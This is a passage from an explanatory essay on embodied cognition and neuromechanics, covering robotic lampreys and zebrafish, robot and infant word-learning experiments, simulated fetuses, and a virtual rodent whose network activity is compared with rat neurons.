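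The robot bends to one side at that segment when cos φᵢ is positive and to the other when it is negative. The first term is the oscillator's own rhythm, with frequency f. The second term represents nerve connections to the neighbouring segments. It is zero when each segment is ψ behind the one in front, so these connections pull the body into a wave. If ψ is a tenth of a cycle, ten segments carry about one complete wave.

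In the last term, Fᵢ is the difference between the water's force on the left and on the right. This difference speeds up or slows down the oscillator, depending on where the oscillator is in its cycle. The constant σ_c sets the strength of the nerve connections, and σ_p sets the strength of the water sensing. If both are zero, every segment beats at the same rate but keeps whatever phase it started with, so no orderly wave forms.

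The researchers could now compare central and sensory control in one body. *Undulatory swimming control with local exteroceptive sensory feedback*, a conference abstract on the model, reports what happened without the nerve connections and without the built-in rhythm.

| Built-in rhythm | Nerve connections | Water sensing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Swims by central control alone |
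| Yes | No | Yes | Swims, with the water keeping the segments in step |
| No | Yes | Yes | Swims, with sensing driving the rhythm |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Swims, and tolerates the most damage |

The second row corresponds to cutting the spinal cord between every pair of segments. A wave still travelled down the body, because when one segment bends, it moves the rest of the body against the water, and sensors on other segments detect the change. The signal that normally runs along the nerves went through the body and the water instead. Someone who studied the spinal cord in a dish could describe every nerve connection correctly and still miss this route, which makes the result one of the strongest arguments in this literature for including the body and its surroundings in a model of a nervous system.

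Thandiackal and colleagues also disabled connections, sensors and oscillators at random. The robot kept swimming fast through more failures when it had both central and sensory control than when it had only one. Herault, Paez and Melo later made the chain of oscillators symmetric from head to tail, which prevented a travelling wave (*Symmetry breaking and gait transition induced by hydrodynamic sensory feedback*, 2024). Feedback from the force of the water restored the wave.

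The robot also swam without sensing the water, so these results don't refute Brown. They show that Sherrington's kind of mechanism can work too, and that a body with both mechanisms is harder to disable. Thandiackal and colleagues suggest this might explain why some vertebrates can still move after a spinal injury.

Yasui and colleagues examined that suggestion in eels. They completely severed the eels' spinal cords, and the eels could still swim shortly afterwards. They then added a second sense to the model, a stretch sensor that responds to the bending of the segment in front. Stretch sensing was important for coordinating the parts of the body on either side of the cut, so water pressure is probably not the whole explanation.

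The model matched the eels only on the further assumption that oscillators behind the cut keep running without any signal from the brain. In many earlier models, these oscillators stop. The robot can't show which is true of eels, but physiologists could find out by recording from an eel's spinal cord.

Stretch sensing also helped the robot crawl on dry ground, where it pushed against pegs, as some long-bodied fish do. With pressure sensing alone, the robot did not move forward. Yasui and colleagues suggest that when such animals first moved onto land, they may not have needed new nerve circuits for crawling.

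### A zebrafish that watches the riverbed

When a current carries a fish backwards, the riverbed appears to slide forwards beneath it. A zebrafish larva responds by swimming in the direction the scene is moving, which keeps it roughly in place. This is another optomotor response, like the reflex in Webb's robot, but it corrects drifting as well as turning.

Liu, Loring and colleagues (2025) built a simulated zebrafish and a robot for *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors*. Because larval zebrafish are transparent, Eva Naumann's laboratory at Duke University had been able to record activity across their brains while the fish watched moving patterns. According to Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision equipped robotic fish*, the researchers worked out the wiring that best fitted these recordings and the fish's behaviour, then put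 it into simZFish, a simulated larva with eyes and fins. The simulation also includes the physics of the water.

Liu and colleagues could then make changes that are impossible in a live fish. By altering the lenses of the eyes and the connections from the retina, they found out why motion in the lower rear part of the visual field drives the response best. Brain recordings had shown that neurons in real zebrafish also respond strongly to that region, but the explanation involved the optics of the eye and what a fish sees as it swims over a riverbed.

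The researchers also showed simZFish patterns that nobody had tried on real larvae, and some of its simulated neurons responded in ways nobody had reported. They looked for such neurons in the brains of live fish, found them, and used what they learned to correct the model. Predicting these responses is much better evidence for the model than reproducing behaviour its builders already knew about. The prediction may not have needed a whole body, though, since a neuron's response to a pattern depends on the eye and the wiring and perhaps not on the tail.

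In simulated rivers, simZFish held its position using only vision. The physical robot, ZBot, was then tested on the same task in a real river, where the current was uneven and the view was cluttered. Duke University's *Robotic fish unlocks secrets of the brain-body connection* describes ZBot as 200 times larger than a zebrafish larva, with cameras for eyes and a motor-driven tail. Using the same circuits as the simulation, it swam against the current.

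Wevolver's *Roboticists reverse engineer zebrafish navigation* quotes Auke Ijspeert, whose laboratory at EPFL built both robot fish, as saying that vision alone is "in principle sufficient" for a zebrafish to hold its position. A real fish can also feel the flow along its sides, touch the bottom and sense its own acceleration. Biologists can remove one of these senses to test whether the fish needs it, but they can't leave the fish with only one sense to test whether that sense is sufficient.

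Other robots have held their position in a steady, uniform current with two pressure sensors and very simple control. Vision is therefore one of at least two senses that can be enough to hold position in some conditions, but experiments with robots can't show how much a fish relies on each.

Researchers were also still improving the match between the circuit and the animal. In *Functional connectivity constrained simulations of visuomotor circuits in zebrafish*, they set the strengths of some of the model's connections using recordings from live fish. This improved the model's response to patterns that changed speed, so the original strengths had not been quite right, even though the simulated fish could hold its place with them.

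### Judging a robot as a model

These robots differ so much that it helps to have a common way of judging them. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, lists seven respects in which models of animals can differ:

1. Relevance: does the model test a hypothesis about a real animal?
2. Level: are its basic units molecules, neurons, whole animals or something else?
3. Generality: how many kinds of animal does it cover?
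4. Abstraction: how much detail does it leave out?
5. Structural accuracy: does it work by the same mechanism as the animal?
6. Performance match: does it behave like the animal?
7. Medium: what is it made of?

All three robots are relevant, and all are physical. They differ more in other respects.

| | Cricket | Lamprey | Zebrafish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Single neurons | One oscillator per segment | Circuit spanning the brain |
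| Abstraction | Four neurons for several hundred thousand, wheels for legs | Ten rigid segments for a flexible body | Cameras for eyes, a motor for tail muscles |
| Structural accuracy | First circuit failed a test on real crickets | Uses known kinds of sensor, but the mechanism is unconfirmed | Predicted neurons that researchers then found |
| Performance match | Right choice of songs, wrong paths | Swims with its connections cut, as eels can | Holds position in a river, at a much larger size |

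Webb's main point about the list is that a good score on one item does not guarantee a good score on another. A physical model is not necessarily more realistic than a computer program, nor a more detailed model more accurate, though people often assume both. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so even a perfect performance match does not establish structural accuracy. Webb's own first circuit matched the crickets' choice of songs well but turned out to have the wrong mechanism.

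Other researchers had to find that out by testing crickets. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, a comment on a later paper by Webb, compares judging a model by its behaviour alone, when biologists already know something about the mechanism, to working with the better hand tied behind one's back. The zebrafish project used evidence about both behaviour and mechanism, since its researchers kept returning to the brains of live fish.

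### What a robot adds to a simulation

The cricket illustrates Hoffmann and Pfeifer's point that building a robot forces a theory to be complete. Biologists had long said that a female turns towards the ear with the stronger signal. Anyone building a robot to do this must also decide whether the robot always turns by the same amount or turns further if the sound is further to the side, and how long it listens before turning.

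A robot won't run with missing parts, but as Webb notes, neither will a computer simulation. The need for completeness is therefore a reason to build a working model, but not specifically a robot. A robot's builder also has to include parts that the theory doesn't cover, such as wheels, and may not know what caused the problem when the robot behaves wrongly. Webb and Reeve had this difficulty with their robot's curved paths.

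Hoffmann and Pfeifer's argument from real physics is stronger, as the experiment with the overhead speaker shows. The robot turned because its two ears did not match exactly. Someone simulating the experiment could easily have added a small mismatch, but probably would not have thought to, and with identical ears the simulated cricket might have stood still.

Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) admit in *The embodied brain*, a review of simulated animals, that simulations can easily produce plausible results and so give researchers false confidence. They also list flight and swimming among the behaviors that remain difficult to simulate. This makes the lamprey a strong case for using a robot, because the forces of the water are part of the mechanism under test. In a simulation, an error in modeling those forces could be mistaken for a discovery about the nervous system.

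A robot's physics is real, but it isn't the animal's. ZBot is an extreme case. How water behaves around a swimmer depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = vL/ν,

where v is the swimmer's speed, L its length and ν the viscosity of the water divided by its density. If the robot is 200 times as long as a larva and swims as many body lengths per second, both v and L are 200 times greater, and Re is 40,000 times greater. For something as small as a larva, water is thick and sticky, and it stops almost as soon as it stops swimming. A large robot glides. The robot's success suggests that the visual circuit can tolerate a very different body, which is interesting, but it does not confirm the details of how a larva swims. A simulation can at least have the right size.

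Simulation has other practical advantages. Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues (2026), in *Swimming with robots*, acknowledge that a simulated fish can have more realistic muscles and tendons than a robot, and any sensor its designer wants. Researchers can also change its body more freely. A robot fish has to be waterproof, and small motors are weak for their size, so robots the size of small fish are particularly hard to build. Many groups now do most of their work in simulation and use a robot to check that the results hold in the real world. The lamprey and zebrafish projects both worked partly this way.

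A physical body alone does not guarantee the coupling that Hoffmann and Pfeifer call indispensable. Ijspeert and colleagues surveyed research on robotic fish, using a chatbot to sort most of the papers and experts to check samples of its work. They found 292 papers that used a robot to address a biological question. In 224 of these, the robot made fixed movements that did not depend on sensor input, and in only 68 (23%) did sensor feedback influence how it moved. A fin flapping on a rail can be very useful for studying how water flows, but it grounds a model of a brain no better than a simulation without a body does.

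The three cases support Hoffmann and Pfeifer on the value of a body much better than on the need for a physical one. In each case, connecting a nerve circuit to a body in a closed loop revealed something about the circuit that studying it alone would have left unclear. A physical body was necessary mainly where researchers could not trust the simulated physics. Like McGeer's walker, a robot is a good check on equations that may have left something out. But the zebrafish project's most impressive result, the new types of neuron, came from a simulation.

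In some experiments, though, a simulation can't replace the robot. To learn how fish in a shoal influence one another, biologists can put a robot among live fish. In one study, sticklebacks followed a robotic fish as they would a real leader. In another, zebrafish accepted a robot more readily if it sometimes followed them than if it always tried to lead. A simulated shoal would have been no use, because its programmers would already have had to know the rules the fish follow.

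## Infants and humanoid robots that learn words through posture

Biologists could check Webb's robot against a cricket's neurons as well as its behaviour. No one has mapped the neural circuits that a baby uses to learn a word, so researchers who build robots to study infants must rely mainly on infants' behaviour. One of their bolder ideas is that an infant's memory for objects and their names depends on its posture. The idea came from a mistake that babies make when they look for a toy.

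### Reaching for the old hiding place

An experimenter hides a toy under one of two lids, at location A, waits three to five seconds and lets a baby reach for it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy under the other lid, at location B, while the baby watches. Babies of eight to ten months typically still reach for A. This is called the A-not-B error, and most babies over 12 months no longer make it. The psychologist Jean Piaget took it as a sign that younger babies do not yet understand that objects exist independently of the baby's own actions.

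In *Knowing in the context of acting*, Smith, Thelen and colleagues (1999) looked for the cause in the act of reaching. Many of their trials used no toy. The experimenter drew the baby's attention to one lid and later to the other, and babies still went back to the first. A false belief about a hidden toy can't explain that. The researchers also found that 10-month-olds searched correctly if they sat for the A trials and stood for the B trials.

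Standing up changes what a baby sees and where it is in relation to the table, so the improvement might be visual or spatial rather than postural. Lew, Hopkins and colleagues (2007) took up this question in *Postural change effects on infants' AB task performance*. In *Cognition as a dynamic system*, Smith (2005) describes another experiment, in which the view stayed the same but babies wore wrist weights for either the A trials or the B trials. When their arms became heavier or lighter between the two sets of trials, these babies also searched correctly, as if they were two or three months older. This is the better evidence that the memory concerns movement, although Smith was citing work still in preparation.

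Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, turned the explanation into a mathematical model. It treats the plan to reach as a field of activation u over all the directions x in which the arm could go. In the standard form of such models,

τ ∂u(x,t)/∂t = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′,t)) dx′,

where τ sets the speed of change, h is a resting level and S is the input. The integral lets neighbouring directions support each other and suppress distant ones (f is a threshold function), so a strong peak can survive after its cause has gone. The input has three parts: the two visible lids, the brief sight of the hiding, and a memory of earlier reaches.

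A cruder calculation with invented numbers shows how the error arises. Suppose hiding the toy at B gives a reach toward B a strength of 1, which decays with a time constant of two seconds, and each earlier reach to A has left a lasting strength of 0.1. After six reaches, A has a strength of 0.6, and B falls below that in 2 ln(1/0.6), or about one second. After only two reaches, it takes 3.2 seconds. A baby allowed to reach immediately should therefore reach to B, and babies do. The memory of a reach specifies how to move the arm from a particular starting position. On this account, the memory no longer applies once the baby stands up, so it stops biasing the baby toward A.

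### A habit to suppress

The developmental neuroscientist Adele Diamond argued instead that the baby has to keep the new location in mind and suppress the habit of reaching to the old one. Both abilities depend partly on the prefrontal cortex, which is still immature. Monkeys with damage to part of this area fail the task in the same ways.

In *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, Diamond also argued that Thelen's group had been studying something other than the usual A-not-B error. Their lids matched the background and were 12.5 centimetres apart, less than half the usual distance. Their babies had four training trials and then six A trials, while most experimenters give only one or two A trials. In the usual version, the error is as common after one reach to A as after three. Babies who have only watched the experimenter retrieve the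 toy at A make the error just as often as babies who have reached for it themselves.

This last finding is a problem for a theory in which the memory of one's own reaches causes the error. Defenders of Thelen's theory could answer that watching also prepares a reach, but then the memory is no longer simply a record of movements made. The posture effect doesn't refute Diamond, since a new posture may weaken the habit that the baby has to suppress. But it does suggest that the habit is tied to a particular way of moving and not just to a place.

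Smith's conclusion that a concept of objects has little to do with the matter goes further than the model supports. The peak in the field guides the baby's hand to something the baby can no longer see, and if the peak is in the wrong place, the baby reaches to the wrong place. By Ramsey's standard, the peak plausibly counts as an internal representation of where to reach.

Researchers now often use the task to measure memory and self-control in infancy. Ramos, Pereira and Baptista (2026), in *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, found 53 papers that did so, with large differences in procedure. They included only papers that used the task this way, so the count doesn't show that Diamond won the argument. The differences in procedure matter because small changes can make the error appear or disappear.

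### Teaching a robot the word "modi"

In the 1990s Dare Baldwin showed that toddlers can learn the name of an object even if it is out of sight when they hear the name. An experimenter shows a toddler one toy on the left and another on the right, several times. With both toys hidden, the experimenter draws attention to one side and says a new word, such as "modi". Later the toddler sees both toys together in a new place and is asked to get the modi. Most choose the toy that used to be on the side the experimenter drew attention to.

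Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015), in *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, proposed that posture connects the word to the toy. Looking at the toy on the left requires a certain position of the eyes, head and trunk, and the toddler takes up that position again on hearing "modi". The researchers built this idea into iCub, a child-like humanoid robot. Its network had one field of units for words, one for the appearance of objects and one for posture, which received the angles of the robot's joints. The word and appearance fields were each connected to the posture field but not to each other.

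Morse, Belpaeme and colleagues (2010), in *Thinking With Your Body*, give the learning rule for an earlier version:

Δw = α xᵢ xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of two units and α is the learning rate. Units that are active together become more strongly connected. When the robot hears a word, activity spreads from the word to postures and from postures to objects, so that, roughly,

score(object) = Σ w(word, posture) × w(posture, object),

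summed over all postures. The robot then looks for whatever in view best matches the winning object.

Suppose each pairing adds 1 to a connection, and only pairings up to the naming count. In Baldwin's task, the robot sees the target twice on its left and the other object twice on its right, then hears "modi" while facing left. The target scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the other object scores 0. If the robot sits while it sees the objects but stands when it hears the word, "modi" becomes connected to a posture in which the robot has seen neither object, so both score 0 and the robot has to guess.

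In a second task, what the robot has previously seen in a location conflicts with what it sees there during naming. The robot first sees the *other* object on the left four times. The experimenter then puts the target there and names it in full view. The other object scores 4 and the target 1, so the robot should choose the wrong object. If the robot changes posture for the naming, the target still scores 1, but the other object drops to 0. The same change of posture should therefore reduce accuracy in the first task and improve it in the second.

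The researchers ran the robot 20 times in each condition, resetting its network every time. They also tested 64 toddlers of about 16 months, 16 in each condition, who sat or stood on a parent's lap. The toys were a cube with beads inside and a plastic garlic press. Each toddler had four chances to pick the target, as did the robot in each run, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Posture at naming | Robot | Toddlers |
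|---|---|---|---|
| Name spoken with both objects out of sight | Same | 71% | 71% |
| Name spoken with both objects out of sight | Changed | 42% | 41% |
| Target named in the other object's place | Same | 36% or 42% | Significantly below chance |
| Target named in the other object's place | Changed | 61% | Not significantly different from chance |

(The article gives two figures for the robot in the third row.) In both tasks, toddlers whose posture changed differed significantly from those whose posture stayed the same, in the predicted direction. In a fifth condition, for the robot only, the two objects swapped sides after their first showing. The robot then chose the target on 46% of tests, no better than guessing.

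The opposite effects in the two tasks are the strongest part of the evidence, because if lifting a toddler up were merely a distraction, performance should have fallen in both. But any change that made the naming feel like a separate occasion, perhaps a change of room, could produce the same pattern by separating the word from what came before. Morse and Belpaeme's group mention that sights and sounds meant to distract children had no such effect in earlier work. Samuelson, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Grounding Word Learning in Space*, likewise found that children used location to connect words with objects but did not use colour in the same way. Both findings favour a spatial explanation, though not necessarily one based on posture.

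### How good is the match?

The toddlers and the robot both averaged 71%, but the standard deviation was 0.20 for the toddlers and 0.41 for the robot. If every toddler had a 71% chance of success on each of four independent tries, the standard deviation would be about 0.23, close to the observed 0.20. If 71% of the robot's runs got everything right and the rest got everything wrong, it would be 0.45. So each run of the robot seems mostly to have either learned the word or not, while the typical toddler was right about three times out of four. Morse and Benitez's group attribute the robot's greater variability to noise in its camera image. Whatever the cause, Webb's warning about performance and mechanism applies here too, because similar averages may come from different ways of learning.

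The samples were also small. With 16 toddlers, the 95% confidence interval for the 71% is about 60% to 82%. In the robot, the benefit of changing posture in the second task is significant only on a one-sided test. More runs would easily have settled whether the program shows this effect, but they would not have provided evidence about children.

The 2015 article is only partly right to present the effects of posture as new predictions that the robot made and the toddlers confirmed. Researchers already knew how children behaved in both tasks without a change of posture, so the robot's results in those conditions reproduced old findings. Smith and Larissa Samuelson had also found, according to the 2010 paper by Morse and colleagues, that moving from sitting to standing disrupted the link between place and name in both tasks. The modellers had given the early robot a special rule that erased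 its connections after a large change of posture. The 2015 toddler experiments are therefore better described as a controlled test of a known effect, in somewhat younger children, than as the discovery of an effect the robot had predicted. Since Smith took part in both sets of studies, a replication by an independent laboratory would be valuable. The evidence is stronger for the basic result without a posture change, which several studies have found.

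Samuelson's group had a rival model that also used space to bring a word and an object together, but then stored the link without spatial information. The model did not specify whether "left" meant left of the body or left in the room, so it made no prediction about posture. The toddlers' results are therefore a reason to add the body to this model rather than abandon it.

These results don't help radical enactivists either. During the test, the experimenters briefly cut off the robot's vision and said "modi", and the units for the target's appearance became active. This activity was an internal state standing in for something the robot couldn't see. The 2010 version could also form direct connections between words and colours once someone confirmed that it had chosen correctly. So children may first use posture to connect a word with a thing, and later be able to do without it. Morse and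 Benitez's group leave open whether anything similar happens in adults.

### A toy held close to the face

Outside the laboratory, a toddler usually hears a new word with several objects in view, and the speaker may not point at any of them. Chen Yu and Linda Smith put small cameras on toddlers' heads to study how they cope with this. According to a summary by Kretch, Franchak and Adolph (2014), toddlers were more likely to learn an object's name if the object was large and prominent in their view when they heard the name. This is naturally the case when toddlers hold an object up to look at it.

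Toddlers' short arms help them learn words by keeping the toys they hold close to their eyes. A toy eight centimetres wide covers about 23 degrees of the visual field at a distance of 20 centimetres, but less than 8 degrees at 60 centimetres. A toy in the toddler's hand takes up nearly nine times as much of the view as an identical one across the table, and may hide others behind it. Pezzulo and colleagues add that the toddler's hand, head and eye movements together keep attention on the chosen object. When an adult names that object, the child can be fairly sure which one the adult means, and so has less to work out.

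Later recordings are consistent with this account. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* (2026), a study of 90 children aged one to three, notes that children tend to hold an object in the middle of their view and that about 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes eye-tracking research in which infants who heard a name during play settled on one object instead of looking around at many.

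None of this establishes that holding the toy *causes* the learning. A toddler who finds a toy fascinating may both pick it up and remember what it is called. Nor does it settle the question raised by the kitten carousel, whether the learner has to produce the view or only receive it. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head camera. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the right one about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The network had no body, but it learned from views that a child's movements had produced. The result suggests that acting matters here largely because it produces good data, and that once the data exist, a passive learner can learn some word meanings from them.

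Robots that act can still learn things that labelled pictures don't teach. In 2025 Prasanna Vijayaraghavan, Jun Tani and colleagues published simulations of a robot arm that learned short commands together with the movements they describe. The arm could carry out verb-noun combinations it had never practised, and did so better after training on more combinations. This extends developmental robotics from single names to simple phrases. The model learned by predicting its visual and bodily sensory input, though, so it is another example of an internal model used for action.

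Posture may also affect how much speech a child hears. Rousey et al. (2026) recorded 64 infants at home with movement sensors and audio recorders. Adults spoke fewer words during periods when the infants spent more time lying on their backs or stomachs. Perhaps adults talk less to babies who are lying down, or lay babies down when they are busy.

### A fetus with its touch sensors moved

Researchers may not rearrange the nerve endings in a baby's skin to study the effect, but they can easily do so in a simulation. Mori and Kuniyoshi (2010), in *A Developmental Nervous System Model for Fetal Reflexive Behaviors*, simulated a fetus in a uterus, with muscles and touch sensors. Rhythm-generating circuits in its spinal cord moved the limbs, and connections from the touch sensors to these circuits and to motor neurons grew stronger when a sensor and its target were active together.

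The researchers compared a human-like arrangement of the sensors, with many on the face, hands and feet and few elsewhere, to an even spread. With the human-like arrangement, the fetus developed more isolated, jerky limb movements and touched its face with its hands more often. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, explains that touching the face with a hand set off dense sensors on both, which strongly reinforced the movement that had caused the contact. The jerky movements always increased first, as they do in real fetuses, and made it more likely that a hand already near the face would hit it.

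Consistent with the simulation, real fetuses often touch their faces from 10 to 12 weeks and seldom touch less sensitive parts such as the chest and abdomen, according to *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*. But a fetus's arms are folded near its face anyway, and its genes may also favour some movements. The simulation shows that the placement of touch sensors is enough to produce these tendencies in a simple nervous system, but not that it produces them in the womb.

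In *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus*, Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues (2016) simulated the same fetal body in two environments. The model fetus, at 32 weeks, had 390 muscles, 3,000 touch sensors and a cortex of 2.6 million neurons. It moved spontaneously for 1,000 seconds, either in a fluid-filled uterus or on a flat, hard bed. Afterwards, the version from the uterus had more cortical regions that responded specifically to the head, an arm, the trunk or a leg.

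The difference came from the signals reaching the cortex. In the uterus, fluid and the uterine wall press on a whole limb at once, so sensors on the same body part tend to respond together. On the bed, pushing down with a leg changes the forces on the back, so signals from muscles in different body parts depend more on one another.

Such differences matter because of the learning rule, which strengthens a connection by up to 0.001 if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it by up to 0.0012 if it fires just after. If the timing is random, the connection slowly weakens. If the time gaps are similar in both directions, it grows only when the sending neuron fires first in more than about 55% of cases. Signals that regularly occur together can pass this threshold, so the cortex learns whatever groupings the body and its surroundings create.

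The researchers then moved both trained cortexes into the simulated body of a newborn. The cortex trained in the uterus had more regions that responded only to the combined sight and feel of a moving arm. Yamada and colleagues suggest that leaving the uterus early might similarly impair learning in premature babies, who have a higher risk of problems with touch and with combining the senses.

This hypothesis is worth testing, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Premature babies may also be ill, and they don't spend their days on a hard, flat board. The model left out the layers of the cortex and everything beneath the cortex, and it used 1,000 seconds of experience to represent weeks. Some of the results have very small p-values, but these come from comparing many sensor pairs, and there were only five simulations in each condition.

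The simulated cortex also had no control over the muscles. The spinal cord moved the body and the cortex received the resulting sensory signals, roughly like the kitten in the gondola, but it still learned a map of the body. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a body and its surroundings organise what a brain receives, but not the claim that the brain must direct the movements to learn. Hospital staff already wrap premature babies or support their position to imitate the enclosure of the uterus, although researchers still dispute the benefits. Comparing how the cortex responds to touch in babies who do and don't receive this care would test the model more directly than further simulation.

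## Simulated worms, flies and rats with model nervous systems

Researchers can check simulations of adult worms, flies and rats against the animals' real nervous systems, which they can't do for a simulated fetus because nobody can record from a fetus's brain in the womb. Researchers have nearly complete wiring diagrams for the worm and the fly, and they can record from a rat's neurons for weeks while it runs about.

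The main tool in this research is the neuromechanical model, which joins a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. As Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe it, the body has realistic shapes and masses, joints with the animal's range of motion, and physical contact with its surroundings. At each small time step, the body's sensors send signals to the network, the network sends commands to muscles or motors, and a physics program calculates the forces and moves the body. The new position then determines the next signals, so the simulated brain, body and world form a closed loop.

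### Replaying a movement and generating one

Researchers can use such a model to replay a real animal's movement. The program finds the angle of each joint at each moment from film, then calculates the forces that must have acted there. Researchers can then estimate things that are very hard to measure in the animal, such as how hard the parts of a fly's body press on each other during grooming. Marin Vargas and colleagues replayed monkeys' reaching movements in a simulated arm to infer what the stretch sensors in the muscles would have registered, and used the results to test ideas about what those sensors are for.

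Muscle activity is harder to infer than force, because animals have more muscles than joints to move. If two identical muscles must together supply 10 units of force, they could split it as 10 and 0, 7 and 3, or 5 and 5, and the movement would look the same on film. Modellers get a single answer by adding a rule, though the animal may not follow it. If the rule is to minimise the sum of the squared forces, for example, the answer is 5 and 5, which gives 50, compared with 58 for 7 and 3 and 100 for 10 and 0.

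Researchers also use simulated bodies to test hypotheses. They build the control circuit they think an animal has, put it in the body, and compare the resulting behaviour with the animal's. Hoover and colleagues put a model jellyfish in simulated water and found that muscle activation spreads across the bell at a speed that matches the bell's elastic bending. This match produces a resonance that makes swimming efficient. A diagram of the jellyfish's nerves could not have revealed this, because the elastic bending depends on the bell.

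Both uses require numbers that nobody has measured, and Wang-Chen and Ramdya distinguish two kinds. Modellers may freely adjust the length of a time step, because it is a setting of the program. They should not adjust the stiffness of a joint or the strength of a nerve connection just to make the animal walk better, because those values are claims about the animal. Similar software tunes both kinds, so it is easy to make this mistake without noticing.

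### A network that learns to move like a rat

The best evidence for the method so far comes from rats. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial neural network to move a simulated rat the way real rats move, then compared the network's activity with that of the real rats' neurons.

Researchers put seven rats, one at a time, in a round arena a metre across, with Cheerios hanging on strings to keep the rats moving. Six cameras filmed the animals for a total of 607 hours. Electrodes recorded from either the motor cortex or the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. Software located 23 points on each rat's body 50 times a second and used them to fit a simulated skeleton with 38 motors at its joints.

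At each moment the network receives the current state of the simulated body and the movement that the real rat made over roughly the next tenth of a second. The first part of the network, the encoder, compresses these inputs into 60 numbers and adds random noise. The second part, the decoder, combines the 60 numbers with the body's current state and sets the turning force, or torque, of each motor.

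Nobody tells the network which torques are correct. It learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward the more closely the simulated rat follows the real one. One part of the reward, for example, depends on the distance d between the two bodies' centres of mass along the ground:

r = exp(−100d²).

If distances are in metres, a simulated rat that is 2 centimetres off scores 0.96, and one that is 10 centimetres off scores 0.37. Other parts of the reward are for matching the real rat's paws, joint speeds and orientation, and a small penalty discourages needless force. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, explains that researchers use imitation because networks that explore freely can find ways to move, but the movements may look unnatural.

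The network trained on about 840 five-second clips. It could then imitate examples of walking, rearing and grooming that it had not trained on, although the simulated rat's position gradually drifted from the real rat's. When the simulated rat strayed too far, the program put it back and started again.

To do this, the network had to learn an inverse model, which is a forward model turned round. It goes from a desired result to the command that will produce it:

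m(t) = G(s(t), s\*(t+1)),

where s(t) is the body's state now, s\*(t+1) is the state it should reach next, and m(t) is the command.

The command depends on the body as well as the movement. Take a limb to be a weight of mass m at a distance l from a hinge. To raise it with angular acceleration α when it is at an angle θ from the horizontal requires

torque = ml²α + mgl cos θ.

Accelerating a 10-gram weight 3 centimetres from the hinge at 100 radians per second squared takes a torque of about 0.0009 newton-metres when the limb hangs straight down and 0.0038, over four times as much, when it is horizontal. Doubling the weight doubles the torque. A network that produces the right torques for 38 motors at once has learned a good deal about the mechanics of a rat's body.

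### Comparing the network with the rat's neurons

No unit in the network corresponds to any particular neuron, so the researchers needed a statistical link between them. For each neuron, they fitted a formula that predicts how many times it will fire in each 20-millisecond interval:

ln λ(t) = b₀ + Σₖ bₖ xₖ(t),

where λ is the expected number of spikes and the x's are either measurements of the rat's movement or the activities of units in one layer of the network. They fitted the weights b on part of the recording and scored the predictions on the rest. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the formula makes the real spikes than a constant firing rate does.

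In both brain regions, the network predicted the activity of most classifiable neurons better than the best measurement of movement did (p < 0.001), even though the network's movements differed slightly from the rat's. The measurements included joint angles, the positions and speeds of body parts, and the forces at the joints. Aldarondo and colleagues report the advantage neuron by neuron, not as an overall percentage. The scores are hard to convert into a percentage because neurons that fire more give the formulas more to predict.

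The first layer of the network's decoder, which combines the desired movement with the current state of the body, predicted neural activity better than the network's raw inputs did. Those inputs include the rat's upcoming movement, so that information alone does not explain the network's advantage, even though most of the neurons fired ahead of movement.

The researchers also compared the network with the brain in a way that did not need a formula for each neuron. They took the average pattern of neural activity during each type of behaviour and made a table of how different each pair of patterns was. Walking might be close to ambling, for example, and far from grooming. They made the same table for the network, and it resembled the brain's table more closely than tables based on movement did. Networks that imitated the rats better also had tables more like the brain's.

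In an *Author Correction* (2025), the team reported a bug that had made spikes from some cells drop out periodically, which led them to exclude good neurons during quality checks. The corrected data contain 2,654 neurons from the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex, up from 843. The conclusions did not change, which is reassuring because the added neurons are a partial replication.

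In the experiment most relevant to the action-oriented view, the researchers trained new networks to control simulated rats with between half and twice the normal mass, or with an unusually light or heavy head. The target movements were the same, and only the forces needed to produce them differed. Many of these networks predicted the activity of real neurons less well, as expected if the mechanics of the rat's own body matter.

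However, many of the altered rats also imitated worse, and the team had already found that poorer imitators resemble the brain less. Some of the loss of resemblance may come from poor imitation rather than the wrong body. The effect was also uneven, and the tables of differences changed only occasionally.

The researchers also trained networks on the same data to predict the result of a command (a forward model) or to forecast the next posture from earlier ones. Neither kind matched the neurons as well. The researchers acknowledge that these networks were not perfect controls, because they learned from worked examples rather than by trial and error.

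Even a perfect match would not show that a brain region does what the network does. In 2015 Risa Kawai and colleagues, from the same Harvard laboratory, reported that rats need their motor cortex to learn a motor skill but not to perform it afterwards. So activity in the motor cortex may look like the output of an inverse model while other parts of the brain produce the movement. Aldarondo and colleagues say that such activity might support learning instead.

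The simulation also allowed an experiment that nobody could do on a rat. Noise was spread unevenly across the network's 60 numbers, in a pattern that changed with the behaviour. The researchers kept the total noise the same but either spread it evenly or swapped the noisy numbers with the quiet ones. Both changes made the simulated rat imitate less accurately and fail more often. The network had learned to keep its noise where it would do little harm, as the minimal intervention principle, a theory of motor control, predicts. The rats' neurons varied across behaviours in a similar pattern.

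The virtual rodent is good evidence that a model of the motor system should include a body. But it does not support radical enactivism, because its resemblance to the rat's brain seems to lie in an internal model of how the body responds to commands.

### Bodies for flies and worms

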